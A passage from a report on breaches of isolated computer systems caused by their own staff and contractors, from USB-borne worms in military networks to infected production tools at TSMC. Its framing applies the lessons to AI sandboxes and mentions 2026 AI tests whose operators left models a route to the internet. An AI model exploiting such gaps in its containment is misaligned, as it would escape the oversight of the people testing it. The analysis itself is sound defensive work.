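# Breaches of isolated computer systems caused by their own users and operators, and the lessons for containing AI

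## What isolation means and who can undo it

In computer security, isolation means separating a computer, a network or a running program from other systems so that harm cannot pass between them. Armed forces isolate the networks that hold their secrets. Power companies and factories try to isolate the machines that control their equipment. Security researchers isolate suspicious software while studying it, and AI developers isolate models while testing what the models can do. The barriers range from a missing cable to a few lines of configuration, and authorized people work on both sides of them.

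Many of the known breaches began when a user or operator of the isolated system carried in a drive, plugged in a contractor's laptop, installed an update or left a network connection open, usually during ordinary work. In 2008, staff brought a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) into classified US military networks on USB drives. In 2026, the operators of several AI tests left the models a route to the internet. The settings have little in common, but both raise the question of which controls help when the person who breaks the isolation means well.

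### Air gaps and sandboxes

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from the internet and from less trusted networks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, specifies that the two systems have no physical connection and that data passes between them "only manually, under human control". Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk from one to the other. On this definition the person is part of the air gap, because data crosses only when someone moves it.

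Standards writers have since argued over the wording but kept the requirement for human action. In October 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of website certificates agree on security rules, weighed several drafts on a mailing list. One required "human intervention and a transfer device" for data to move. Another kept Shirey's text and added "or wirelessly", which covers machines that have no cable but do have a working Wi-Fi card. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied that overcoming the separation should require physical manipulation. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of attacks on air-gapped networks, uses a looser definition that also counts "logical" disconnection, where software settings keep systems apart. The stricter definition is more useful for studying breaches, because a setting can change without anyone touching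 the equipment.

A sandbox is a confined environment in which a program or an AI model runs with limited access to anything outside. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that a web page loaded into the visitor's browser and that usually could not reach the visitor's files or network. Code in a browser tab runs under similar limits today. The computer itself is typically online throughout, so the confinement depends on software and on whoever configures it.

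*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions such as running commands or editing files. In its scheme, each component can access only part of the file system, has limited network access, and gets no passwords or keys unless someone grants them explicitly. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) uses "sandbox" more broadly, for a "bounded, instrumented assurance environment", meaning the whole experiment around an AI system, including the measuring equipment. A test environment has to both contain the model and produce a believable measurement, which is difficult because a bare machine with no tools or connections is easy to contain but gives testers little idea of how the model would behave with the tools it normally has.

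Two more terms apply to both air gaps and sandboxes. The boundary is the set of physical and software barriers that separates an isolated system from the rest of the world. If a dental practice keeps its X-ray computer off the internet, the boundary might consist of an empty network socket, a switched-off wireless card, and the lock on the surgery door. A permitted channel is a route across the boundary that the operator allows on purpose, such as a USB stick used to take X-ray images to the computer at the front desk.

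### Why useful systems have permitted channels

A perfectly isolated computer, which nothing could enter or leave, would be useless. Images have to get out of the X-ray machine, and eventually a technician will have to repair it and update its software. Industrial plants have the same needs on a larger scale. *The Air Gap Myth and Reality*, an article from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers, notes that plants usually have to bring in patches and files from vendors. It adds that temporary remote access, which lets an outside specialist work on the system from elsewhere, "is usually legitimate and approved". NIST's official advice on USB devices in industrial plants also treats carrying files between the plant's owner and an integrator, the firm that assembles a control system, as normal work. It recommends checking that each file has arrived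 unaltered.

Isolation also has drawbacks that push operators towards opening more channels. *Air-gapped systems*, by the Norwegian assurance company DNV, points out that air-gapped machines are late to get security patches and the threat updates that antivirus tools and intrusion detectors rely on. An outside team can monitor such a system only if the system sends data out, which weakens the gap. If something goes wrong, responders have to work from inside. DNV adds that operators tend to trust everything behind an air gap and so relax their internal security. A well-isolated system may therefore be hard to reach but unusually easy to damage once something has reached it.

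Guri is right that isolation removes direct online access, and with it the large class of attackers who have no way to get a drive into the building. But people still need to move files, and without a cable they use drives and laptops, which are harder to watch than a network link. That is some reason to doubt the value of an air gap, though for some equipment there is little alternative. Control systems can be 10, 20 or 30 years old, an official of the US Department of Homeland Security told Congress in 2011, and their owners cannot simply add modern protections. The official said owners could either enclose the equipment in a secure environment or reduce the risk of running it connected. Because files still have to move in and out of an isolated system, its operator should count the permitted channels as part of the isolation and guard them accordingly.

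AI sandboxes have permitted channels for equally ordinary reasons. The model needs to receive its task and return its answer, and a model that writes software also needs software components written by others. Many operators provide these through a package service, an internal server that supplies components so that isolated machines don't have to fetch them from the internet. One of the 2026 incidents involved such a service in OpenAI's sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* states more generally that a sandbox no longer protects completely if a component can "communicate through an unfiltered channel".

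### Keeping threats out and keeping a program in

Militaries isolate networks to keep threats out. Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, the head of the Indian Air Force, gave the usual reasoning at a security summit in Delhi in November 2026: "Our networks are air-gapped, so people cannot do cyber attack on that" (Free Press Journal, *'Espionage, Not Honey Trap'*, 2026). The protected party, meaning whoever the isolation is meant to protect, is the air force, including the staff and contractors who act for it, and it is inside the boundary while the threat is outside.

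In an AI sandbox the positions are reversed, because the possible threat is the program inside and the protected party is outside. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for AI coding agents on Apple computers, calls such agents "untrusted system components" and lists what may go wrong when they run unconfined, from leaked data to installed malware. The sandbox protects the user, whose files and passwords the agent could otherwise reach. In a cyber evaluation, which tests how well an AI model can find and exploit security weaknesses, the operator needs protection, and so does anyone whose real systems the model might be able to reach in addition to the simulated targets.

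Whether the protected party is inside or outside the system is a better guide to the kind of isolation than the direction of traffic it blocks. A military network also keeps its secrets from leaking out, and a sandbox may also keep outsiders from tampering with a test. An employee who brings an infected drive into an air-gapped plant endangers the employer, who therefore has a strong reason to prevent it, whereas a tester who leaves a sandbox open may endanger strangers, who did not agree to the test and cannot inspect its settings.

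Both kinds of isolation are vulnerable to the people who have legitimate power over the boundary. These people hold the keys to the server room or the password to the firewall, and the work would stop if they didn't. A guard can turn away a stranger with a USB drive far more easily than the engineer who came to install this month's update.

### The unwitting insider

An unwitting insider is a person with legitimate access who causes a breach without meaning harm. The closest published definition comes from the CERT Insider Threat team at Carnegie Mellon University, which worked for the Department of Homeland Security. The team first set it out in 2013, and the Software Engineering Institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) gives both the original and a revision. The definition has four parts:

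- The person is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner.
- The person has, or had, authorised access to the organisation's network, system or data.
- The person contributes "through action or inaction without malicious intent".
- The person causes harm, or makes serious future harm substantially more likely, to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information or information systems.

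The revision added the word "unwittingly" to the last part and extended the list of assets to others, such as financial systems.

The added word "unwittingly" refers to the harm, so the definition still covers people who knowingly break a rule without intending the harm that follows. The team's footnote gives the example of a guard who knows the rule about checking badges but ignores it, and unintentionally admits someone who sets the building on fire. The guard still counts under the definition. This matters for isolated systems because people often knowingly break a rule against crossing the boundary to get a job done. The word "inaction" matters as much, because it covers an administrator who never closes a connection that someone opened for last month's repair.

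Charging a phone can be enough to break a network's isolation. *Removable Media Is Still OT's Biggest Blind Spot*, an account of a panel discussion on the trade site IIoT World, describes a plant operator who plugged a phone into the USB port of a control screen to charge it. The phone shared its mobile connection by default, which connected the isolated network to the outside, and nobody noticed. The story is a speaker's recollection and names no plant, so it is weak evidence, but the incident meets every part of the definition.

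The CERT definition covers harm to the insider's own organisation. For AI tests it must also cover harm to others, because a model that leaves its sandbox may damage someone else's systems. The rest of the definition still applies, since the tester has authorised access, means no harm, and contributes to the harm by acting or failing to act.

Spies and thieves differ from people who breach isolation by mistake, even when both use the same route. Guri lists Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning and Harold Martin, who had legitimate access to US government secrets and took them deliberately. Snowden reportedly copied documents onto portable storage devices. A well-meaning technician might plug the same kind of device into the same port, but has nothing to hide, so a background check or the threat of prosecution does little to prevent the mistake. Talk of "insider threats" often blurs the two groups.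 Dixit's further warning that air gaps had shifted the danger to insiders was about espionage, and the Free Press Journal reported it alongside the trial of an officer for passing secrets to a suspected Pakistani operative. ISA's *The Air Gap Myth and Reality* lists spies, criminals and tired or lazy staff in a single sentence about what an air gap cannot stop.

The standard vocabulary of attacks has no term for an insider who causes a breach unknowingly. Shirey defines an attack as an intentional act and divides attacks into those that begin inside the security perimeter, with an authorised person who misuses access, and those that begin outside it. The breaches in this report usually involve both an outsider who wrote the malicious program and an insider who unknowingly carried it in. When an operator leaves an AI test open, there may be no outside attacker at all.

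This section also sets aside laboratory demonstrations by researchers, most prominently Guri, that malicious software on an isolated computer can leak data through radio emissions, light, heat or sound. Guri places these leaks in the last stage of an attack, after the software is already on the machine. To get it there, an attacker has to rely on such things as using portable drives, compromising a supplier, exploiting a configuration mistake or deceiving an employee. The demonstrations therefore start from a breach that, in many real cases, an unwitting insider has already made possible, so they don't show that physics alone can defeat an air gap.

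It is hard to say how common such insiders are. The CERT team had collected 110 cases of unintentional insider threats by 2014, and 44 of them involved phishing or other deception of staff. It warned that organisations are reluctant to report these incidents, that reports often lack detail, and that case studies do not support general conclusions. The same caution applies to breaches of isolated systems, whose owners have more reason than most to keep quiet, so the public record is much better evidence of how these breaches happen than of how often they do.

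### How isolated the "isolated" networks are

The best-known evidence that industrial networks are less separate than they should be is Sean McGurk's testimony to a U.S. House subcommittee in May 2011. McGurk directed the national cybersecurity centre at the Department of Homeland Security, which had carried out hundreds of vulnerability assessments in the private sector. He said the assessors had never found a company's operations network, which runs the physical equipment, separated from its enterprise network, which serves its offices. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

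These figures count links to the office network, although people sometimes repeat them as if they counted links to the internet. Most companies' office networks do have internet access, so the equipment was typically one step removed from the outside. A few sites with 200 or more links would pull the average well above the number at a typical plant. The figures are also 15 years old, and McGurk gave no breakdown. He did not say that the sites were a random sample or that their owners all believed them to be isolated.

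The count of zero is more informative than the average. If a random sample of 200 sites contained no separated network, it would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of all networks were separated. The assessments may have favoured companies with problems, but only a very strong bias could hide a large number of separate networks. McGurk did not say who had made the connections, but it was probably not intruders. Employees and contractors ordinarily link a company's own networks because they need production figures in the office or a way to fix a machine without driving to the plant.

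Air gaps can fail even when they really exist. Guri cites a count by the security company ESET of more than 17 hacking tools and campaigns designed to attack air-gapped networks, many of which spread on USB drives. Attackers would have little reason to build such tools if every supposedly isolated network had a forgotten cable. An inspection of the wiring can find a connection the owner did not know about, but not staff carrying things across a real air gap.

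The evidence on AI agents is thinner, and it concerns a failure to set up any boundary in the first place. Developers have released many agent sandboxes over the past year, but *SideKernel* reports that most users of coding agents do not run one. The paper calls this finding anecdotal. If it is even roughly right, most of these agents work directly on their users' own machines, where the users have left them without any thought of harm.

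## USB drives carried in by staff

Staff carrying files on USB drives have brought malicious software into some of the most carefully guarded networks in the world.

### The infection of US military networks in 2008

The best-documented case began at a US base in the Middle East. In *Defending a New Domain*, a 2010 article in *Foreign Affairs*, William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, traced it to an infected flash drive in a military laptop. A worm on the drive, later known as agent.btz, passed to a network run by US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region. It then spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

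The article leaves out who plugged the drive in. The Associated Press (2010) wrote that a foreign spy agency had carried out the breach "by inserting a flash drive into a U.S. military laptop", which suggests that a spy plugged it in. Lynn was clearer in a talk in New York on 30 September 2010, where he said that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to transfer data from the unclassified network to the classified one. CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD*, a web page that reprints the Defense Department's report of the talk, also quotes him as admitting that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Lynn did not name the person or describe the files. He did not suggest that the person knew about the infection, so on his account this was an unwitting insider doing a routine transfer.

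The public learned slowly about the attack, which CHDS dates to October 2008. *Malware Targets U.S. Military Computers* (Campbell, 2008) reported that by early December, Pentagon officials had acknowledged that agent.btz had infected some of their systems, and Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had briefed President Bush. The officials gave few details. In June 2010 General Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, spoke of "a serious intrusion into our classified networks", and The Washington Times (2010) had to confirm with Pentagon officials that he meant the thumb-drive infection.

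Operation Buckshot Yankee, the effort to remove the worm, took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) quotes an officer who took part and was alarmed by "how fast it spread, and how hard it was to respond". The worm copied itself between drives and computers, so any unchecked drive could reinfect a clean computer.

The scale of the military's networks made things worse. By Lynn's figures, it had 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices, and it seems to have had no usable list of them. General Kevin Chilton led US Strategic Command, which had a central part in defending the networks. He asked how many computers there were and how they were configured, and could not get an answer in over a month. An organisation without such a list can't easily tell which of its machines an infected drive has touched, or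 when it has finished cleaning them.

Afterwards, the armed forces sped up the introduction of a new threat-detection system and made security training and software patches mandatory. In June 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the military's scattered cyber units to merge into Cyber Command. Lynn presents Buckshot Yankee as the turning point. Shachtman agrees that it hastened the merger, but adds that senior officers were already considering one before November 2008.

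### Whether spies were responsible

Lynn and the officers who spoke to Shachtman agree about the role of the USB drives, the speed of the worm's spread and the long clean-up. They disagree about whether a foreign government was behind the worm, and none of them has shown that it got any secrets out.

Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on the drive. His claim carries some weight because, as deputy secretary, he presumably had access to the classified forensic work, but he published none of it. When Shachtman pressed him, he answered that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" and declined to say more. That is a weaker claim than the one in his article, because a worm can be tied to an agency that didn't put it on this particular drive.

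Some of the people who had worked to contain the worm were unconvinced. One officer told Shachtman that months into the forensic work the origin "was never clear". The officer said Russian hackers had used the code before, "But who knows?" Shachtman describes agent.btz as a variant of SillyFDC, a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a "Very Low" risk in 2007, and asks why an intelligence agency would use such a feeble tool. Lynn conceded that it was not the most capable threat, but argued that if something so modest could compromise the military's networks, the military needed a new approach. He was probably right about the defences, but this has no bearing on who sent the worm.

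The worm's simplicity is poor evidence either way, because an agency that knew soldiers were carrying drives between networks would not have needed anything more sophisticated. ESET (2021), a review of malware aimed at air-gapped networks, notes that some analysts attribute agent.btz to Turla, an espionage group that Western governments have linked to Russia, and that other experts doubt it. Even a firm attribution would establish only who wrote the code. A self-copying worm spreads wherever people take their drives, and Campbell reported that this one had circulated for several months before it reached the military. The public record does not rule out the possibility that spies wrote it and released it against another target, and that an American then picked it up by chance.

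Lynn wrote only that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control", and the Associated Press noted that he did not disclose what, if anything, had been taken. Shachtman doubted that much could have leaked, because the military's secret and top-secret networks had "only the thinnest of connections to the public internet", so the worm would have had trouble reporting to its owner. But by ESET's account, the drives that brought the worm in could also have carried data out, because its review covers only malware with some hidden offline means of communicating with the attacker, and it includes agent.btz. Whether the drives did carry data out is unknown, and officers involved in the clean-up said that they could not tell.

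### The ban on removable media

Strategic Command banned thumb drives and other flash media in November 2008. Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) lists memory sticks, memory cards and the cards inside cameras among the banned items. Charette's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* gives a longer list that includes digital cameras, handheld computers and printers. Whichever list is right, the ban covered many things that people used daily.

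A total ban is easy to understand, but staff still had to move files, and Garamone (2010), in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans*, reports that users "had to turn to alternative means". Route Fifty describes the ban as unpopular and "potentially unenforceable". The second criticism seems plausible, because the military could not count its computers and so could hardly have checked what people were plugging into them.

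The ban lasted 15 months, until Strategic Command issued an order on 12 February 2010 that allowed flash media again, this time with restrictions. FCW's *DOD details strict flash drive rules* (2010) reports that staff could use only drives the government had bought and owned, and that personal drives remained forbidden on every Defense Department computer. Staff could use approved drives only for essential work, and only as a last resort when no authorised network would do.

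In practice many people noticed no change, because the order let each service decide when its networks were ready. Within a week, *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now* (U.S. Army, 2010) reported that the Army was keeping its ban while it studied the question. *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network* (Hoggatt, 2010) reported that the Air Force's ban was still in place in March. Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport planes, had a working group preparing for the rules to change. *Flash media ban still in effect, cyber defense group softens mission impact* (Ferrero) warned the command's staff not to jump to conclusions, because thumb drives were "still a no-go".

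It is hard to tell from the public record how much the ban helped, because the military was also removing the worm from its computers at the time. If that clean-up took nearly 14 months from the autumn of 2008, it ended around the turn of 2010, a few weeks before Strategic Command eased the ban. The ban very likely helped, because it cut off the worm's means of spreading, but the armed forces were unwilling to keep it permanently.

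### Infected drives in Japan's army

Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, its army, had a similar infection 16 years later, even though it already had scanning rules. The army keeps classified information on a closed network, and staff may bring in outside data they need on portable storage. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026), which relies on internal army documents seen by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says the army received eight USB drives in March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake in central Japan. Six of them carried the same malware.

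Nobody noticed the infection for almost a year. In February 2025 a soldier at Itami, near Osaka, complained that a computer was running slowly, and a scan found the malware. Investigators found that staff had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data, including unit movements. The malware had earlier links to a Chinese hacking group, but, as in the American case, this does not explain how it reached the army's drives.

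Newsweek reported that the infection happened despite several safeguards, including a requirement to scan outside drives on receipt and again during use. But the army later concluded that a member had brought in the infected drive used at its regional headquarters, outside official procurement, and that nobody had checked it for viruses before use, according to 三村 (2026), in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*, an article on a Japanese security site. The army could not trace the drive's origin.

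The two accounts are not fully consistent. According to the June account, the drives were delivered to the army during a disaster, while according to the September account, a soldier carried one in. Both could be true if someone accepted the drives in the confusion of a relief operation and later used them at headquarters, though that is a guess. The September finding matters more for anyone designing controls, because the army had a rule that might have caught the malware and the people handling the drive didn't follow it. The drive was never scanned, though a scanner might not have recognised the malware.

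The government's response went beyond the army. On 2 July 2026 the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that the interior ministry was preparing to survey local governments' use of USB devices across the country, according to TechNews' *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本啟動全國自治體大調查* (2026). A survey is a sensible first step for a government that does not know how many of its offices depend on USB drives.

### Malware built to cross air gaps

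ESET's 2021 review covers far more than two armies' experience, since it includes every publicly known malware family designed to work across an air gap. There were 17, including agent.btz, and four of them were revealed in the first half of 2020.

The ESET team, led by Alexis Dorais-Joncas, worked mainly from findings that more than ten organisations had published over the years, and did some analysis of its own where technical details needed confirming. Air-gapped malware had no precise technical definition, so the team had to choose one, which it says led to some lively arguments. It settled on malware that sets up a hidden offline means of communication between the isolated system and the attacker, whether data flows only outwards or in both directions. The team had no samples of three of the malware families and knew of them only from Vault 7, a collection of leaked documents about the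 US Central Intelligence Agency's hacking tools.

Although some of the families were 15 years apart, all 17 used USB drives to carry data in or out of the isolated network, and all 17 attacked Windows computers. ESET found no case, proven or suspected, in which any of them sent data through the physical effects that Guri has demonstrated in the laboratory, such as fan noise. Some people claim to have seen such attacks, but nobody has published an analysis of one that other experts have reviewed. An organisation with limited money should therefore deal with its USB drives before it defends against these effects.

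ESET also classes all 17 frameworks as espionage tools, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* quotes ESET's explanation that Stuxnet also collected information about Siemens engineering projects on the machines it infected. That is accurate, but it makes "espionage" a broad category. A plant manager who read that all known air-gap malware is for spying might wrongly conclude that the plant's machinery was safe.

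ESET divides the malware families by whether the attacker could work entirely remotely. In the more common kind, the attacker first gets into an ordinary internet-connected computer, often by email, and waits for a member of staff to use a USB drive there and then on the isolated network. The employee may have no reason to suspect their own drive, which they have carried between the same two desks for months. In the rarer kind, the evidence points to someone on site who prepares the drive, and often to a knowing accomplice. Most of these tools therefore seem to have been designed to exploit staff who routinely carry drives between the networks for legitimate reasons and don't know they are helping an attacker.

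Some malware families required the employee only to plug in the drive, while others also required them to open something that looked like a normal document or installer. Telling staff to be careful about what they open could help only against the second kind.

ESET's figures can't show how often air gaps fail, because they cover only malware that somebody discovered and made public. Malware is unusually hard to discover on isolated networks, because security companies find new threats largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and a computer with no connection can't send them. ESET calls this a "significant blind spot". The oldest sample in the review, from a tool called USBStealer, dates from 2005, but no one described the tool publicly until 2014. Other tools of the same age may still be undiscovered.

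The definition also affects the result. It excludes malware that entered an isolated system but had no offline way to communicate with its maker. That rules out most ordinary viruses, and would rule out a purely destructive program that needed no further instructions. An offline channel needs some way across the gap, and people already carry USB drives across it, so it is less surprising than it first appears that all 17 used USB drives. The finding is still informative, because the attackers could have chosen another medium and, as far as anyone knows, never did.

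### GoldenJackal

The discovery of an espionage group called GoldenJackal soon showed that ESET's list of 17 was incomplete. According to *Mind the (air) gap*, a conference talk by an ESET researcher (Porolli, 2024), the group has been active since at least 2019 and targets governments and diplomats in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. It was therefore already active when ESET drew up the list, but the first public description of it, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, did not appear until 2023.

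ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a series of attacks on a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. The attackers had tools that could reach air-gapped systems, and they had replaced an older set with a more flexible one. They used some of the organisation's computers to collect files that looked interesting, some to pass instructions to other machines, and some to send the stolen material out.

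ESET describes the tools and the infected computers in much more detail than the people who worked at them. The attackers' purpose was to steal confidential information. Government employees presumably carried the drives in the course of their work, as with the other tools that attackers run remotely, but this is an inference from the tools' design. The case adds to the 2021 review. A group with at least three years' practice was active in one organisation for nearly two years, which suggests that it had found the method dependable enough to keep investing in it.

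### Drives with a security certificate

Attackers have also targeted the more secure USB drives that organizations can buy to reduce this risk. These drives have built-in encryption and access controls, and some governments certify particular models for official use.

In June 2018 Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, reported that an espionage group known as Tick had targeted a type of secure USB drive made by a South Korean defence company and certified under the country's security guidelines. Tick's malware worked only on Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which were badly out of date by then. Palo Alto Networks took this as a sign that the intended targets were isolated machines that nobody had updated.

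Palo Alto Networks had no altered drive to examine, so it could not say whether the attackers had tampered with the drives at the factory or later in the supply chain. It suspected that the attacks had taken place years earlier. It did not identify any employee who had carried such a drive into a building, or what task they were doing. The case is therefore good evidence of the attackers' aims but weak evidence that they achieved them.

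In October 2023, Kaspersky reported a long-running spying campaign against government bodies in the Asia-Pacific region. The campaign worked through a particular kind of encrypted USB drive that officials used to store files and move them safely between computers. Kaspersky found only a small number of victims, which fits an operation that chose its targets carefully. It could not match the attackers to any group it knew.

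Encryption protects the files on a drive if the drive is lost, but it doesn't show that software already on the drive is safe. The certificate may do some harm if staff skip a check because of it that they would make on a free drive from a trade fair, though neither company reported this happening. The American rules of 2010 relied heavily on the idea that government-owned drives are safer than personal ones. That is probably true on average, and the Japanese army would have done better with such a rule if its staff had followed it. But a determined attacker can still target the approved model because staff trust it.

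### Ordinary malware that arrived by accident

Many infections of isolated systems involve no spy. In July 2008, a few months before agent.btz reached Central Command, a worm designed to steal passwords for online games, Gammima.AG, turned up on laptops aboard the International Space Station. The station had no direct internet connection at the time. The suspected source was a memory card or USB drive that an astronaut had taken into orbit, though NASA did not say publicly whose it was or what was on it.

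The crew used the laptops for tasks such as email and nutrition records, and the machines had no link to the systems that controlled the station. NASA called the infection a nuisance and said that it was not the first of its kind. Everything on the station has to be brought there by rocket, under what must be some of the strictest baggage rules anywhere, yet malware had reached it more than once. The rules were presumably concerned with weight and fire, so checks under them would not have detected a worm on a memory card.

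In April 2016, Reuters reported that the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Bavaria had found two common malicious programs, Ramnit and Conficker, on a computer system associated with the equipment that moves nuclear fuel rods. The system, which the plant had refitted in 2008, displayed data. There was also malware on 18 removable drives, mostly USB sticks, that staff used with office computers. The operator said the infection posed no danger because the affected system was not connected to the internet. It also said it had tightened security at the plant.

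The operator did not identify who carried the malware to the fuel-handling system or what job they were doing. Because drives in the offices were infected, an employee or contractor probably brought it over on a similar USB stick, perhaps while transferring data or servicing the software. No one has suggested that it was deliberate. Both programs had infected huge numbers of computers around the world, and a plant with hundreds of staff and many USB sticks was bound to encounter them eventually.

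In both places the isolation failed to keep the malware out but probably limited what it could do. A program that steals game passwords is harmless if it can't send them to anyone, and the same goes for much of what Ramnit and Conficker were written to do. Critics of air gaps tend to overlook this benefit. But it applies only to malware that needs a connection, and a program that damages files does not need one. The lack of a connection may also have helped the infection survive, since Ramnit and Conficker were both more than five years old in 2016 and any up-to-date antivirus product would have recognised them.

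## Contractors who bring in equipment and connections

Operators of isolated plants rarely write the software that runs their equipment, so they depend on outside engineers to install, update and repair it. Those engineers bring USB drives, laptops and new machines, and some set up data lines back to their own offices. Malware has entered a power station, a chip factory and a nuclear plant through such routes. It may also have reached Iran's uranium centrifuges through contractors, though a Dutch newspaper has reported that a recruited agent carried it in.

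### Why plants depend on outside engineers

The manufacturer of a turbine or a chipmaking machine usually supplies the computer that controls it, with software that few people outside the company know how to change safely. Plant staff could install an ordinary Windows security patch in a few minutes, but they tend to wait until the manufacturer has tested it, because a patch that interfered with the control program might stop the machine. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, has installed tens of thousands of production machines. At a news conference in August 2018, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that patching the ones that ran Windows 7 required the suppliers' help and was possible only during downtime, according to Chen in the *Taipei Times*.

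Removing malware can also take outside help. ICS-CERT (2012), the US Department of Homeland Security's response team for industrial control systems, reported finding sophisticated malware on two workstations critical to running a power plant. The plant had no backups of either, and a botched clean-up could have seriously impaired operations, so ICS-CERT worked out the procedure with the company that had supplied the control system.

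Security staff at a plant choose the software on the plant's own computers and can inspect those computers at any time. A contractor's laptop belongs to the contractor's employer, which wrote its rules with its own offices in mind. The contractor may also have used the laptop at several other customers' sites that month, where it could have picked up malware that nobody had noticed. A new machine poses much the same problem, since the customer can't see what happened to it in the supplier's workshop. When a data line connects the two companies, each may assume that the other is guarding it.

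### A technician's USB drive at a US power plant

In early October 2012, an American power company told ICS-CERT about a virus in a turbine control system. The plant was shut down for scheduled equipment upgrades, and a technician from an outside firm had loaded software updates from a USB drive without knowing it was infected. The virus affected about ten computers on the control network and delayed the plant's restart by roughly three weeks.

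The virus extended the plant's planned outage for upgrades by three weeks. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Turbine control system at US power plant suffered virus attack* (2013) slightly misstates the damage by reporting that the virus kept the plant offline for three weeks.

Nothing suggests that anyone aimed the malware at a power station. ICS-CERT called it "crimeware", which Turbomachinery Magazine explains as software for financial crimes such as identity theft, and another released copy of ICS-CERT's report identifies it as a variant of the Mariposa virus. Similarly common malware did no reported harm on a computer at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant, but the American company lost three weeks. ICS-CERT does not explain why the recovery took so long. The two workstations without backups at the other plant suggest that a lack of backups is a likely reason. An operator has to be confident that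 the turbine controls are clean before starting the turbine, and may need the supplier's engineers to confirm this.

ICS-CERT also does not say whether the company had a rule about scanning contractors' drives, or whether anyone scanned this one. Afterwards it advised keeping antivirus software current, managing patches and controlling the use of removable media. ICS-CERT gives everyone this advice, so it is at most a hint about what was lacking here.

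A scan of the technician's drive would probably have caught the virus. At the plant with the two infected workstations, an employee asked the company's IT staff to look at a USB drive that was working only intermittently. The employee routinely used it to back up control system settings. The IT staff plugged it into a computer with up-to-date antivirus software, which raised three alarms, one of them for the sophisticated malware. An ordinary product that could detect that malware would very likely have detected the well-known criminal program on the technician's drive.

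ICS-CERT described the incident in one paragraph and named neither the power company nor the contractor, so outsiders can't check the story or learn what the contractor's own rules were. However, the paragraph does come from the agency that took the company's report.

### New equipment at TSMC

The technician in 2012 carried in malware on a drive, which a guard could in principle have stopped at the gate. The malware at TSMC arrived inside a production machine the company had bought.

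A virus outbreak at TSMC began on the evening of 3 August 2018 and hit computer systems and production machines at several of the company's factories in Taiwan. Two days later TSMC (2018) blamed "misoperation" during the installation of software for a new tool (a production machine). At a news conference afterwards, the company said that the tool had been connected to its private network without first being scanned for viruses on an isolated system. From there, the virus spread through the network to machines at other plants. It was a variant of WannaCry, a worm that had forced organisations around the world to suspend work the year before. The factories making the most advanced chips took the longest to recover.

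TSMC recovered faster than the American power plant. It had about 80% of the affected machines working again by 2 p.m. on 5 August and, according to its accounts for the year, all of them by 6 August. Fortune (2018) reported that no virus had previously brought down a TSMC facility.

The three days of disruption still cost TSMC NT$2,596 million, or US$85 million, according to its annual report for 2018. Larger figures also circulated because the company first estimated the effect at 3% of the quarter's revenue, then cut this to 2%, or about US$170 million. Those estimates include revenue from late shipments, which TSMC expected to make up in the following quarter, whereas the US$85 million is the cost it recorded in its accounts. That cost is about 1% of the revenue TSMC had forecast for the quarter, which fits its estimate that gross margin would fall by one percentage point.

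Wei said the incident was "caused entirely by a failure to follow protocol", and denied rumours of a targeted attack, an agent inside the company or sabotage with a USB drive. The company had received no ransom demand, and the virus had not encrypted any data. The annual report also attributes the mistake to TSMC's own staff, and says that they did not know about the malicious software in the new equipment. But it adds that the company's firewalls had failed to stop the virus from spreading. "Entirely" was therefore too strong, because although the missed scan let the virus in, its spread to other factories also depended on how TSMC had set up its network.

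The supplier's role is unclear. Wei said that tools straight out of the box do not normally carry viruses, but would not name the tool or its supplier, or say whether TSMC would take legal action. The malware could have come from the supplier's factory or from a laptop used to prepare the machine. TSMC was responsible for the scan, but it is not publicly known whether the supplier had promised to deliver a clean machine.

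TSMC responded by making the check harder to skip. It introduced an automated system to prevent the installation of unprotected tools, and Wei said the new arrangement would block any unverified device from joining the private network. This seems the right lesson, because a company that has installed tens of thousands of machines will probably miss a scan now and then if it relies on staff to remember, even very careful ones.

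### A consultant's data line at Davis-Besse

A drive or a machine crosses the boundary once, and someone can inspect it when it arrives, but inspecting a data line once is of little use because the line stays open after the engineer who set it up has left.

In January 2003, the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio had been shut down for 11 months because workers had found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had no air gap. Its network was linked to the corporate network of its owner, FirstEnergy, and that network connected to the outside world through a firewall. Plant staff believed that the firewall protected them, according to OODA Loop (2003).

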